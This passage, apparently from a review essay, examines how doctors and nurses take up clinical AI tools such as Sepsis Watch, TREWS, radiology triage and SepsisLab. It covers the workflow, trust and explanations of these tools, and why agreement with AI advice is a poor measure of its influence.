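The nurse was right about the purpose of the system, but the doctors' doubts were reasonable. A patient flagged four hours ahead will often look well, and so will a patient flagged by mistake. Neither the doctor looking at the patient nor the nurse on the phone looking at a red card can tell which it is. The model's scores come without reasons. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, described being asked why the system had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

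Nurses generally deferred to doctors. One told Sandhu and colleagues that there was no point in arguing if a doctor was not worried about sepsis, because the doctor had seen the patient and the nurse had seen only a screen. The warning therefore had the least influence on doctors who did not already suspect sepsis, even though they were the most likely to learn something from it.

Other calls came too late to tell the doctor anything new. One doctor at Duke complained that ordering a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. By then the doctor had already considered infection and judged that it did not require the full sepsis treatment. One doctor's impression can't show how often this happened, but the Michigan audit found a similar pattern in the first Epic model.

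Doctors also reported both missed cases and false alarms. One recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, as well as false alarms about patients whose chronic lung disease had flared up. Nurses had a higher opinion of the model. They saw patients with high scores turn out to have sepsis, and the project team gave them data on the programme's success. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, especially on cases they had missed but Sepsis Watch had caught.

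### The work of making a prediction acceptable

Nurses worked out for themselves how to make the calls. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Many first asked whether it was a good time. Some mentioned the patient's cough or a recent lactate test early in the call to show that they had read the record and were not just passing on a score.

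Some doctors had never heard of the programme and asked who was calling. Nurses heard that some doctors feared being sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The nurses had no working relationship with most of these doctors and were asking more senior colleagues to reconsider a decision.

Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation*. In their account, the new system disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses, and the nurses had to repair them before anyone could benefit from the predictions. They did this by managing doctors' feelings as well as passing on information. Hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work, and little of it appears in the patient's record.

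Although the new role was partly a burden, nurses took pride in it, and one preferred it to lifting and cleaning patients on the ward. Nurses often felt uneasy about calling the doctor when the record contained little information, so they sometimes waited for more results. Waiting gave them a better case to present, but patients lost part of the four hours that the model was meant to gain. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the model predicted well even in a patient's first hour, so some of these delays were probably unnecessary.

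Doctors found a human voice harder to ignore than a pop-up message and said it caused less alarm fatigue. But the calls also made work for them. One doctor described every call as "completely disruptive," and the attending physician still had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the message on. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whom doctors had already started treating or clearly ruled out.

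Any effect of Sepsis Watch is hard to attribute to the model alone. One doctor described becoming more alert to sepsis at the thought of the nurses upstairs watching and getting ready to phone. If patients received treatment sooner, the reason may have been the model, the nurse's reading of the record or the doctor's wish to avoid another call. A hospital that bought only the model would not get the nurses' review or their phone calls.

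Nurses can also filter out mistakes. *Organising New Technologies* describes two hospitals that used the same algorithm to detect sudden kidney damage. One sent the results straight to the wards, while the other sent them to specialist nurses who could spot diagnostic errors. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses in another hospital system forwarded about 55 percent of a sepsis model's alerts to doctors. Patients whose alerts were forwarded were more likely to get antibiotics in time, possibly because the nurses told the doctors, or because they chose the patients who were most obviously ill.

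### What radiologists do besides finding abnormalities

Radiology has abundant digital images and too few radiologists, so it has attracted many AI developers. Most of their products help detect something in an image. In *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers tend to start from what a model can do and only later look for a use. They cite a review in which 98 percent of studies of AI in radiology from 2015 to 2019 tested models on old data. Another review examined 62 models for COVID-19 in chest images and found none that were clinically useful.

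Zając and colleagues visited nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya to see how 18 radiologists and four radiographers (the staff who take the images) worked with chest X-rays. They asked the radiologists how AI could help while the radiologists were working, hoping that people in the middle of a task would describe real problems rather than look for a use for an existing product.

The researchers divide the radiologists' work into selecting, interpreting and reporting, and they found all three stages at sites in both countries. A program that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray helps mainly with interpreting, so it may do little for a radiologist who is held up while selecting or reporting. A vendor could measure the program's accuracy perfectly and still miss this, because the usual test starts after someone has chosen the image and ends before anyone writes the report.

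The kind of help clinicians needed also differed between sites. The researchers conclude that a useful system has to adapt to the type of site, the user's expertise, the situation and the patient. For example, a specialist in a large hospital may have no use for a second opinion that would reassure a less experienced colleague working alone. This is a problem for vendors who want to sell the same product everywhere.

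The study was part of a project to develop a chest X-ray system. The researchers went to Kenya partly because the company that planned to sell the system did much of its business there. They also studied radiologists' work before their AI was part of it. Radiologists may know what slows them down but still be wrong about which tool would help them work faster.

Zając and colleagues also describe two earlier systems that failed in emergency departments. One, in a US university hospital, was meant to help doctors decide whether to admit patients with heart problems, but it needed blood test results that arrived after the doctors had already decided. The other, in a large Canadian hospital, gave advice that was technically correct but not useful. It did not connect with the hospital's other software and was based on a poor model of how staff worked.

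### Surgeons and the notes behind a risk score

For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026), Lee, Narayanan and colleagues spent about 100 hours over six months watching emergency and trauma surgeons use the electronic health record at a teaching hospital. They also interviewed 15 surgeons and other staff. A surgical care provider and a sociologist did the fieldwork together but kept separate notes. The surgical care provider wrote mostly about how the team reached decisions, and the sociologist wrote mostly about the pace of work and who did what.

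Staff spent three to four hours of a 12-hour shift on the record, yet much of the record was unreliable. One resident, a doctor in training, had copied the previous day's note, which still listed a feeding tube that staff had removed. A surgeon knew that a note wrongly described a wound as closed with staples but had no time to correct it. Another surgeon always chose "moderate" for the severity of a patient's condition on the billing form.

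Billing rules explained much of this. Surgeons believed the rules required details they considered clinically pointless, so they added them, and the notes grew so long that important facts were hard to find. One surgeon defined a good note as one that "meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Staff often relied on conversation instead. A nurse practitioner expected nobody to read the whole note, so took more care over presenting the patient aloud on the ward round.

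A model trained on such notes could learn the surgeon's habit of choosing "moderate" as if it described the patient. A language model that summarised them could report the missing feeding tube clearly and confidently. The errors may also be more common when they matter most. Lee and colleagues found that some surgeons usually corrected notes while others accepted them unchanged, but that even the careful ones let more errors pass on busy shifts.

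The surgeons did want help predicting risk. Attending physicians constantly asked how a patient was doing and whether to operate. One used an existing risk score for emergency surgery and wanted the record to supply it automatically. Residents seemed to have to work out the score for each new patient. Surgeons were most interested in forecasts of outcomes that would change their decision or help them discuss it with the patient. So surgeons have a use for a risk tool, but the hospital may first have to change why and how people write notes.

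### Which problems recur

Staff in very different places struggled to work as fast as they had to and still give a system the input it needed. That input was a sharp photo in Thailand and a full medical history in Pinggu, and in the surgical department it would be an accurate note. A better model might handle more blur or missing text, but it can't recover information that is absent from the input, so somebody has to spend time collecting it.

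Late advice was another common problem. The US heart tool gave its output after the decision to admit, Duke's nurses sometimes phoned after the doctor had already considered sepsis, and Pinggu's doctors had usually chosen a diagnosis before they looked at the list. This happened in wealthy hospitals as well as poor clinics, so money alone does not prevent it.

Professional rank also mattered in more than one country. Beede and colleagues report that Thai nurses hoped the AI would help them prove their readings to doctors who dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. Nurses at Duke had an AI result to show doctors, but some doctors didn't believe it. A prediction can support a nurse's judgement only if the doctor already has some reason to trust the prediction.

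Other obstacles were more local. Slow uploads delayed screening in some Thai clinics, which a better connection would fix without any change to the model. In Thailand and Pinggu, patients often had to travel elsewhere for the next step. Duke largely didn't have this problem, since a doctor who accepted a warning could order antibiotics on the spot. Fear of lawsuits came up at Duke, while doctors in Pinggu worried about having to pay for a prescription that the insurer refused to cover.

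Researchers have watched so few systems in use that the list of common problems could change as they visit more places. Of the 21 studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, only eight covered tools that clinicians were using in practice. The review left out imaging systems such as the Thai one.

Observers also cannot tell from a few sites how common a problem is. The best figure from Thailand, that the system rejected more than a fifth of images, is a count that an audit could produce. The observers explained the figure by reporting that many nurses were working in badly lit rooms with a queue outside. Without them, Google might have concluded that nurses needed more training with the camera. Okolo argues that the developers should have involved nurses and patients before introducing the system, and a few days in those rooms would probably have revealed the poor lighting.

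It is harder to observe whether anyone was harmed. An observer can watch a patient leave with a referral and hear that the journey would cost a day's wages. To learn whether that patient later went blind, researchers would have to follow many patients for years and compare them with others whom the AI had not screened. Similarly, an observer at Duke could not have known whether a nurse who waited an hour for more test results had delayed a patient's antibiotics or spared the doctor a pointless call.

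## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask doctors why they dismiss an alert, which observers have to guess. But many of the clinicians interviewed had never used the system in question with real patients. Parsons and colleagues, who searched for studies up to July 2024, screened 4,855 and included 21 in their review. They had wanted to include only tools in clinical use, but found so few that they also accepted prototypes and mock-ups. Eight of the tools were deployed, including Sepsis Watch, Brilliant Doctor, TREWS (a sepsis alert) and an Austrian system that predicts delirium.

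Parsons and colleagues could not estimate how common each complaint is because they did not have the original transcripts. Their review is more useful for understanding the reasons behind the complaints, and those reasons are often the same for very different tools.

### What to do with a percentage

In five of the studies, clinicians questioned whether a risk expressed as a percentage was useful. Percentages helped them decide which patient to see first but were hard to interpret for a single patient. One emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored their hospital's sepsis score because "it has not proved helpful to what we do next."

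Suppose a nurse has time to visit only one of two patients, whose risk scores are 31 and 22 percent. The nurse can go to the first without knowing what 31 percent means or whether the scores are well calibrated. But a doctor deciding whether to treat that patient has to compare 31 percent with a treatment threshold, which the score does not include.

The team behind the Austrian delirium tool replaced its percentages with three risk categories soon after the launch, which clinicians found easier to act on. The categories are defined by thresholds, so it matters who chooses those thresholds. Clinicians in four studies wanted to be able to adjust thresholds to suit local patients and workflow. Some also wanted thresholds to match each clinician's own approach to treatment, but that could make a patient's alerts depend on who was on duty.

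Clinicians also doubted that a percentage applied to an individual patient. A cardiologist shown projections for patients considering a mechanical heart pump objected that a patient "has his own things that make him special." That objection is a good reason to depart from the prediction if the doctor knows something relevant that the model does not include. Otherwise it is an argument against using any statistics, including clinical trial results.

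Clinicians generally responded more warmly to systems that recommended something specific, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, but the recommendation still had to make sense. One intensive care doctor who saw a prototype suggest a very small dose of fluid compared it to "sprinkling water on her." In another study, critical care pharmacists liked the idea of a tool that recommended doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, but often did not follow its advice. Parsons and colleagues report that the tool gave no explanations, which may be why, but some of its doses were also impractical with the available forms of the drug.

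Behrens, Noteboom and Brooks (2026), in *Provider Perspectives on Sociotechnical Alignment of Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe a tool that does take such limits into account. The 11 clinicians they interviewed in the US veterans' health system valued being told which antibiotics were restricted and what the alternatives were. The hospital system's pharmacy staff maintain the tool's guidelines and logic. Even so, the clinicians complained of too many alerts, poor data and a loss of autonomy, so these problems are not limited to machine learning.

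### Explanations that name something to change

Clinicians in 13 of the 21 studies wanted to know which measurements had most influenced a prediction. They had little use for explanations that cited the patient's age, because they could not change it. An anaesthetist who tried a prototype that predicted surgical complications asked how to reduce the risk: "What should the blood pressure be to decrease risk, right?"

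An explanation of a prediction usually can't answer the anaesthetist's question about how the patient would respond to treatment. TREWS, for example, puts a star beside a measurement if replacing it with the average value would change the patient's risk score a lot. The star only shows how the model responds to a different number. The pneumonia program that had learned to associate asthma with survival could have accurately listed asthma as a reason for a low score, but a doctor who acted on that explanation could have endangered the patient.

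Some clinicians in three studies saw this problem themselves and asked for factors that cause the outcome, rather than ones that merely occur alongside it. To provide these, developers would have to estimate treatment effects as well as risk.

### Knowing the patient

Many clinicians said decision support systems lack what clinicians learn at the bedside. A senior doctor in Germany described forming an impression of a patient's general condition as the patient comes through the door, before looking at any data. Clinicians responded with a "long, awkward silence" when one research team presented them with made-up patients.

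The objection is weaker when the clinician does not know the patient either. Clinicians in three studies thought a system could be very helpful in such cases, for example on a night shift. The system can also use nursing notes that doctors rarely have time to read.

Parsons and colleagues suggest teaching clinicians that a model can predict well without bedside information. A doctor's impression may still improve on the prediction, but combining the two is difficult. Suppose a doctor thinks a sepsis score is too low because the patient feels hot and seems confused. If the model has already counted the patient's temperature but not the confusion, the doctor should adjust only for the confusion, and to do that the doctor needs to know what went into the score.

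Some clinicians add their own knowledge by changing the input. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch clinician who would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how such a patient might respond to treatment. This is a reasonable way to account for fitness when the model has no field for it, but the model was trained on patients' real ages, so the altered prediction could be worse than the original.

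Clinicians usually said that a system influenced them indirectly, by making them more confident in a decision or prompting them to reconsider it. When they disagreed with its output, some re-examined the patient, ordered a test or consulted a colleague, though a software log might record only that they had dismissed the advice. Parsons and colleagues consider this second look a benefit because it can protect against tunnel vision. It also takes time and may lead to unnecessary tests, and clinicians' accounts do not establish how often it catches a mistake.

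### A sepsis alert that waits

At Duke, doctors often rejected early warnings about patients who still looked well. The developers of TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University) delayed its alerts to address the same problem.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. All had used TREWS for at least six months. The system monitors patients' records and estimates their risk of sepsis, taking account of chronic conditions that can look like sepsis. When it sends an alert, the doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives, and can order treatment from the same page.

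After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality team, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. Doctors could then check the alert against something they could see in the patient or the record. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped doctors trust it.

Clinicians find a warning easiest to accept when they can confirm it themselves, but by then they may not need it. In the Michigan audit of the first Epic model, doctors had usually ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, so an alert issued only after organ dysfunction will sometimes concern a patient whom the doctor is already treating. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later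 finding that the patient had sepsis.

Most of the clinicians could not explain how TREWS differed from a system with fixed rules, and some wrongly believed that it only checked whether measurements crossed set limits. They still used it, and learned to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients and by listening to colleagues. They also valued being able to question its developers, who attended staff meetings. One clinician wanted to understand the motivation behind the tool because "I'm applying the judgment of the creators of that tool."

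TREWS also compared well with the alert it replaced, which one physician called "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the patient's record. All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS, but staff used to a better system might be less impressed.

Henry and colleagues also cite two years of data from five hospitals. TREWS sent 31,591 alerts for 469,419 patient encounters, and clinicians evaluated 89 percent of them. For most systems, the figure is between 6 and 45 percent unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. The 89 percent includes alerts that clinicians looked at and dismissed, so it measures how often they paid attention to alerts rather than how often they agreed with them. Of the alerts they evaluated, 38 percent were for confirmed cases of sepsis.

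Adams and colleagues then studied deaths in the five hospitals among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This relative reduction of 18.7 percent implies a fall from about 18 to 14 percent. For patients whom the system had also marked as high risk, the reduction was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

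TREWS was in use for all of these patients, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without the system. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may go unanswered because the team is small or overwhelmed, and those conditions could harm the patient with or without TREWS. Doctors may also respond fastest when the diagnosis is easiest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the study did not randomise clinicians' responses, so the adjustment may have missed other differences. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the technology, and one of the interview study's authors works there.

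*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, attributes much of TREWS's better record than the first Epic model's to clinicians' involvement in its design. The interviews make this plausible, since clinicians asked for the delay. But the commentary acknowledges that the two systems also had different training data, targets and hospital support. To separate these causes, researchers would need to introduce the same model with and without clinicians' involvement.

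### Whether there is a problem to solve

Clinicians in one workplace can disagree about whether they need a system at all. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that uses AI to sort chest X-rays. If the AI marks an X-ray as normal, the doctor can act without waiting for the radiologist's report, which arrives by the next day. If the AI marks it as abnormal, the radiologist prioritizes it and reports the same day.

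Radiologists normally report within about an hour. One doctor said reports could take two or three hours on busy days, and worried that an urgent case might be among those waiting. This doctor thought the AI met a need. Another thought an hour and a half was "not too bad for polyclinic" and saw no reason to change. A third wanted the institution to explain what the programme was for.

The AI could save only a little time. One doctor estimated ordering two chest X-rays a day among 40-odd patients. Over ten weeks in 2025, the AI marked 30 percent of the clinic's X-rays as normal. At that rate, this doctor could skip the wait for about three patients in a five-day week.

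The clinic's choice of threshold is one reason the share was so low. Before the launch, the programme's team lowered the threshold from the default 0.15 to 0.10 so that the AI would miss fewer abnormalities. In their tests, the lower setting gave a sensitivity of 93.2 percent and a specificity of 71.7 percent. In use, the AI marked 410 of 587 X-rays (70 percent) as abnormal, which made priority much less meaningful, and doctors complained that it flagged too much. The clinic had set the threshold locally, as clinicians in the earlier studies had asked, but a threshold that suits a safety team can still frustrate the doctors. Many doctors nevertheless believed that radiologists had become faster, though Kuang and colleagues did not measure this.

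The tool most helped doctors who were already confident at reading X-rays. They were willing to act on a clear result, while less confident colleagues preferred to wait for the radiologist. By contrast, clinicians in the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed generally expected junior doctors and non-specialists to benefit most. Both can be true, because a less experienced doctor has more to learn from the AI but may be less willing to rely on it.

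Almost everything the doctors liked depended on a radiologist still checking every X-ray. They described this as a safety net for patients and for themselves. Without it, one said, "100 percent of the responsibility" would fall on the family doctor. If a hospital let the AI clear normal X-rays alone to save radiologists' time, it would remove the doctors' main reason for accepting the programme.

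The study avoids some common weaknesses, since the doctors had used the tool with real patients and everyone the researchers approached agreed to take part. But a fellow physician interviewed them at work, and a colleague who had overseen the programme's introduction attended two of the sessions, so some doctors may have softened their criticism.

### What doctors and developers want to know

Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked eight Dutch clinicians what they would want to know about an AI tool, and eight AI experts what clinicians should be told. Both groups thought that clinicians need to know which patients a model learned from. As an example of why this matters, the paper describes INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool designed to estimate the risk that breast cancer would return in patients who had finished treatment.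 It gave inadequate recommendations when others used it to help choose patients' initial treatment.

Clinicians and experts differed more over what else to communicate. Mingels and colleagues later analysed the same interviews and found that clinicians emphasised what to do with an output and how much weight to give it, while the experts concentrated on performance measures and the model's technical settings. One expert said doctors know that a higher AUC is better and that 0.5 means random guessing, but "then it stops." The same expert thought most doctors assume the AUC applies equally to every group of patients.

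A single AUC can also hide how a model's accuracy changes during a patient's stay. The first Epic model seemed accurate when measured over whole stays, but it did no better than guessing before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, when an early warning would have been most useful.

The clinicians in these interviews may want more information than most of their colleagues do. Only eight of the 26 clinicians Mingels invited took part, compared with eight of the 11 invited experts. Eight of the clinicians who declined said they had no time, and they might have asked for less to read. The interviewer also asked mainly about information and showed everyone three sample documents describing an AI model, which would tend to encourage requests for better documents.

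### Whether explanations build trust

Clinicians often say they would trust a system more if they understood it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79 percent agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust. The clinicians who used TREWS, however, saw little need to understand how it reached a particular result, and many did not have time to look at its explanations.

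Experience may account for the difference. Most of the Emory clinicians had never used AI in their clinical work, whereas the TREWS users had spent months watching their system succeed and fail. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive care clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They similarly argue that explanations help establish trust at first but matter less, especially to experts, once clinicians have seen how well a tool performs.

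Neither study followed people over time, so this is still a hypothesis. None of the Australian clinicians reported using an AI-driven tool, and they were judging a prototype on a screen, so they could only predict how their need for explanations would change. The TREWS users might not have cared much about explanations even in their first week.

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians respond to conflicting explanations. They showed the clinicians an alert predicting that a patient would deteriorate, with two lists of the main reasons for the prediction. Two methods had produced the lists from the same data, and for one patient the lists ranked different factors first. This did not worry most of the clinicians, who said they would examine the patient anyway and cared more about whether the alert was right.

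Every alert in this exercise was correct, but in practice a doctor doesn't yet know whether an alert is correct, which is why an explanation might be useful. The clinicians also tended to favour explanations that matched their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred a list because it "fits with my ground truth." If clinicians judge explanations this way, a plausible list of reasons could make them trust a wrong prediction.

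Explanations seem to matter less when clinicians can check the result by looking. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer care professionals and one AI developer. The interviewees did not see a lack of explanation as a significant obstacle for tools that read images. A radiologist can inspect the spot that the AI has marked, which isn't possible with a risk score such as 31 percent. The Singapore doctors liked the coloured map that showed where on the X-ray the AI had found something. But when the map lit up in many places at once, they could no longer use it to decide where to look, and one doctor described being unable to make a decision.

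### Preferences on paper

Surveys can measure these attitudes, but the answers depend on the patient clinicians imagine. In the Emory survey, 75 percent of clinicians said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward. The share fell to 47 percent for a ward patient who was getting worse and 44 percent for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals start with low-risk uses, where trust is highest, and extend AI to sicker patients later.

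The researchers got a different result from the survey when they interviewed five doctors and other prescribers about a case of septic shock. The clinicians were sceptical about AI advice on routine steps, such as the first dose of fluid, and more open to it for difficult decisions, such as which vasopressor to use. Clinicians may trust AI most with stable patients because a mistake would do less harm, but those are also the patients for whom they need it least. A hospital that follows the survey could therefore start with the uses that its staff accept most readily but that help them least.

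The survey also asked what clinicians wanted AI to do. The most popular choice was help selecting antibiotics, which 41 people picked, while 28 picked sepsis prediction. Developers have put a lot of work into predicting sepsis, but many of these clinicians would apparently rather have help with the treatment decision that follows.

The 57 clinicians rated avoiding disruption to workflow as what matters most when a hospital introduces AI, slightly above better outcomes for patients. But only seven of the 22 who had used AI in their work named workflow disruption as a barrier, while 12 named poor training and 12 named a lack of trust. With so few users, the order of these barriers could easily change in a larger sample. Some users may also have been describing tools they opened when they chose, which interrupt less than alerts do.

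It is unclear how far these figures apply beyond Emory. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, flyers and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Even if the 57 were a random sample, the confidence interval for the 44 percent figure would run from 32 to 57 percent. Parsons and colleagues cite a larger survey of 247 clinicians, in which those who saw a better fit between a system and their tasks had a stronger intention to use it. That supports the idea of task-technology fit, but clinicians who intend to use a system may not end up using it.

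Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts recommending a different type of intravenous fluid. Several of the researchers were also involved in a trial of the real alert. Ten clinicians preferred the version that let them opt in to the recommendation over the one that required them to opt out, and eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Each pair differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which feature they preferred. A clinician may prefer an opt-in alert because it is easier to ignore, and if so, fewer patients might get the better fluid. To find out, researchers would have to record which fluid clinicians order with each version.

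## Experiments with test cases and prototypes

Experiments with prepared cases let researchers try out designs that no hospital has bought. Most of these studies are small, and some collect only clinicians' opinions of a prototype.

### Ignore, trust or negotiate

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four sepsis patients on a screen while thinking aloud. The patients' data came from real hospital records, and the advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, the dosing system trained with survival as its only reward. For both fluids and vasopressors, clinicians could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

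Every clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw recommended doses in a line of text. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the AI classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments, ranked by the AI's score and coloured by how often doctors had given each one to similar patients. After each decision, clinicians rated their confidence and the difficulty of the case on seven-point scales. When they had seen advice, they also rated its usefulness and its effect on their confidence.

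Clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful with the chart of measurements than as text alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence about 1.1 points higher. Some of the increase may reflect practice, because everyone saw the versions in the same order. The explanations made little difference to the treatments clinicians chose. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42 percent of the time with each version of the advice, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen its recommendation. In 24 decisions, that is a difference of about two.

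The recordings showed why the average had barely moved. Seven clinicians seemed to ignore the AI, as nothing they said suggested it had influenced any decision. Two trusted it enough to accept at least part of every recommendation. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how unsure they were. The other 12 negotiated, accepting part of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. One of these 12 agreed with the AI's general plan and was willing to let it set the amount of fluid. Another would have given fluids first and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded.

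Even the negotiators made half of their 36 decisions without influence from the AI. They still rated its usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for everyone else. Seniority did not explain the differences, and both of the clinicians who always accepted something were senior doctors. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients, so the study cannot show whether the seven who ignored the AI were right to do so.

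### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

Researchers often measure reliance by counting how often a clinician's decision matches the AI's advice. This works badly when a recommendation has several parts. In the invented example below, the AI recommends starting both fluids and a vasopressor.

| Doctor | Plan before seeing the advice | Decision after seeing it | Full match with the AI | Advice changed the decision |
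|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Both | Yes | No |
| B | Fluids | Fluids now, vasopressor in two hours if needed | No | Yes |
| C | Neither | Fluids | No | Yes |
| D | Fluids | Fluids | No | No |

The usual measure would count only doctor A as relying on the AI, although the advice changed only B's and C's decisions. Counting partial matches doesn't solve the problem, because all four doctors would then count as relying on it. In a trial, researchers who recorded only complete acceptance could conclude that doctors had rejected the system even though it was changing many patients' treatment.

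Researchers can ask doctors for a plan before showing them the AI's advice, but this may change how the doctors respond to it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful.

### A prototype that suggests the next test

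The AI Clinician recommends a final decision. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* that existing sepsis alerts are flawed because they too focus on the final decision. They interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model. One emergency doctor said that following the tool strictly would put staff three to four hours behind their own diagnoses. Staff had to respond to an alert even if they had already started treatment. The same doctor estimated that emergency physicians already face more than 20 interruptions an hour. The software listed the factors behind each score, but only one of the six clinicians knew this.

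The researchers divide diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and making a decision. The alert gave a conclusion at the last step, which the doctors regarded as their own job, and did not help with the other three. The team therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that forecasts a patient's risk over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the forecast is and suggests up to five tests that would make it more certain. A doctor can select a test and preview how much its result would probably narrow the forecast's range.

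SepsisLab estimates uncertainty by filling in the missing test results with many plausible values and recalculating the risk each time. If the answers vary widely, the missing results matter. For each missing test, it then simulates possible results and works out how much uncertainty would remain on average:

expected benefit of a test = current uncertainty − average uncertainty once the result is known

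SepsisLab suggests the laboratory test that is expected to narrow the range of a patient's estimated risk the most. Suppose the range is 10 to 60 percent, a spread of 50 points. If a lactate result would reduce the spread to 20 points and a white blood cell count would reduce it to 40, SepsisLab would suggest lactate first. On past records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.89 with 9.6 percent of them chosen by this method, and 0.90 with all of them.

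Suggesting a test leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and gives them something specific to do. A bad suggestion is also usually less harmful than a wrong diagnosis, since it may lead only to an unnecessary blood test. But the method is designed to reduce the model's uncertainty, while the doctor needs to decide whether to treat. If a doctor would treat anyone with a risk above 20 percent, narrowing the estimate from 40–90 percent to 60–70 percent would not change the decision. A test that moved the estimate from just below 20 percent to just above it would be more useful, even if it reduced the uncertainty less. The range also reflects only the missing results, so the model could still be wrong even when the range is narrow.

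The same six clinicians tried SepsisLab on the records of ten past patients, half of whom had sepsis. All six liked the forecast and the test suggestions. One said that if the model needed certain tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." That is encouraging for adoption, but it also suggests that some doctors would order tests simply because the software suggested them. Another clinician warned against showing too much information at once. The researchers had designed the prototype around these six clinicians' complaints and did not compare their decisions with and without it.

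### A prediction in the corner of a slide

In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) paid more attention to where clinicians would see a prediction. They worked with teams that decide whether to implant a ventricular assist device, a pump that takes over part of the heart's work. For many people with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, the pump is the only chance of living longer, but many patients die soon after the operation.

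Earlier fieldwork had shown that these doctors were unlikely to look for computer advice. They considered most cases straightforward and made many decisions in corridors or on ward rounds. Nurse practitioners and coordinators used the computer, but the senior doctors who made the decisions seldom did. However, the whole team met every week to discuss patients, with a computer in the room. Yang and colleagues therefore designed software to prepare the meeting's slides from patients' records and put a small chart of predicted survival in the top right corner.

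They wanted the chart to be "unremarkable", meaning it would fit into the routine without demanding attention. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Zimmerman compared this to electricity, which people notice only when they don't have it. If the prediction matched the team's opinion, the team could move on. If it didn't, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior doctor would feel some pressure to explain the decision. A nurse who disagreed could point to the chart instead of claiming to know more than the surgeon.

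The researchers interviewed 17 clinicians at three hospitals, and none objected to having predictions in the meeting. Nurses and coordinators especially liked the slides, which would save them work and make their concerns more visible. But the idea depends on people noticing a chart that they can usually ignore. At one hospital, most people at the 40-seat table sat too far away to read the screen. Another hospital had already tried typing patients' data into a prediction model for its meetings, and gave up after a year when journal articles reported that the model was badly calibrated.

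The chart also left out some of the team's concerns. Nurses and coordinators worried about patients' quality of life after the operation, which a survival curve does not show. One surgeon explained that hospitals' ratings depend on how many patients die compared with the number expected, so after several bad results a team may have to choose lower-risk patients for a while. A better prediction would not remove either conflict, though it might make it harder for the team to avoid discussing them.

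Yang and colleagues could not test whether the chart would slow down a doubtful decision, because the hospitals would not let them show predictions for current patients. They used synthetic cases instead, which produced the awkward silences that Parsons and colleagues mention in their review. One clinician thought a prediction showed that a pump would be futile, while others thought the same prediction showed that the patient needed one immediately.

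### More confidence, with no clear gain in accuracy

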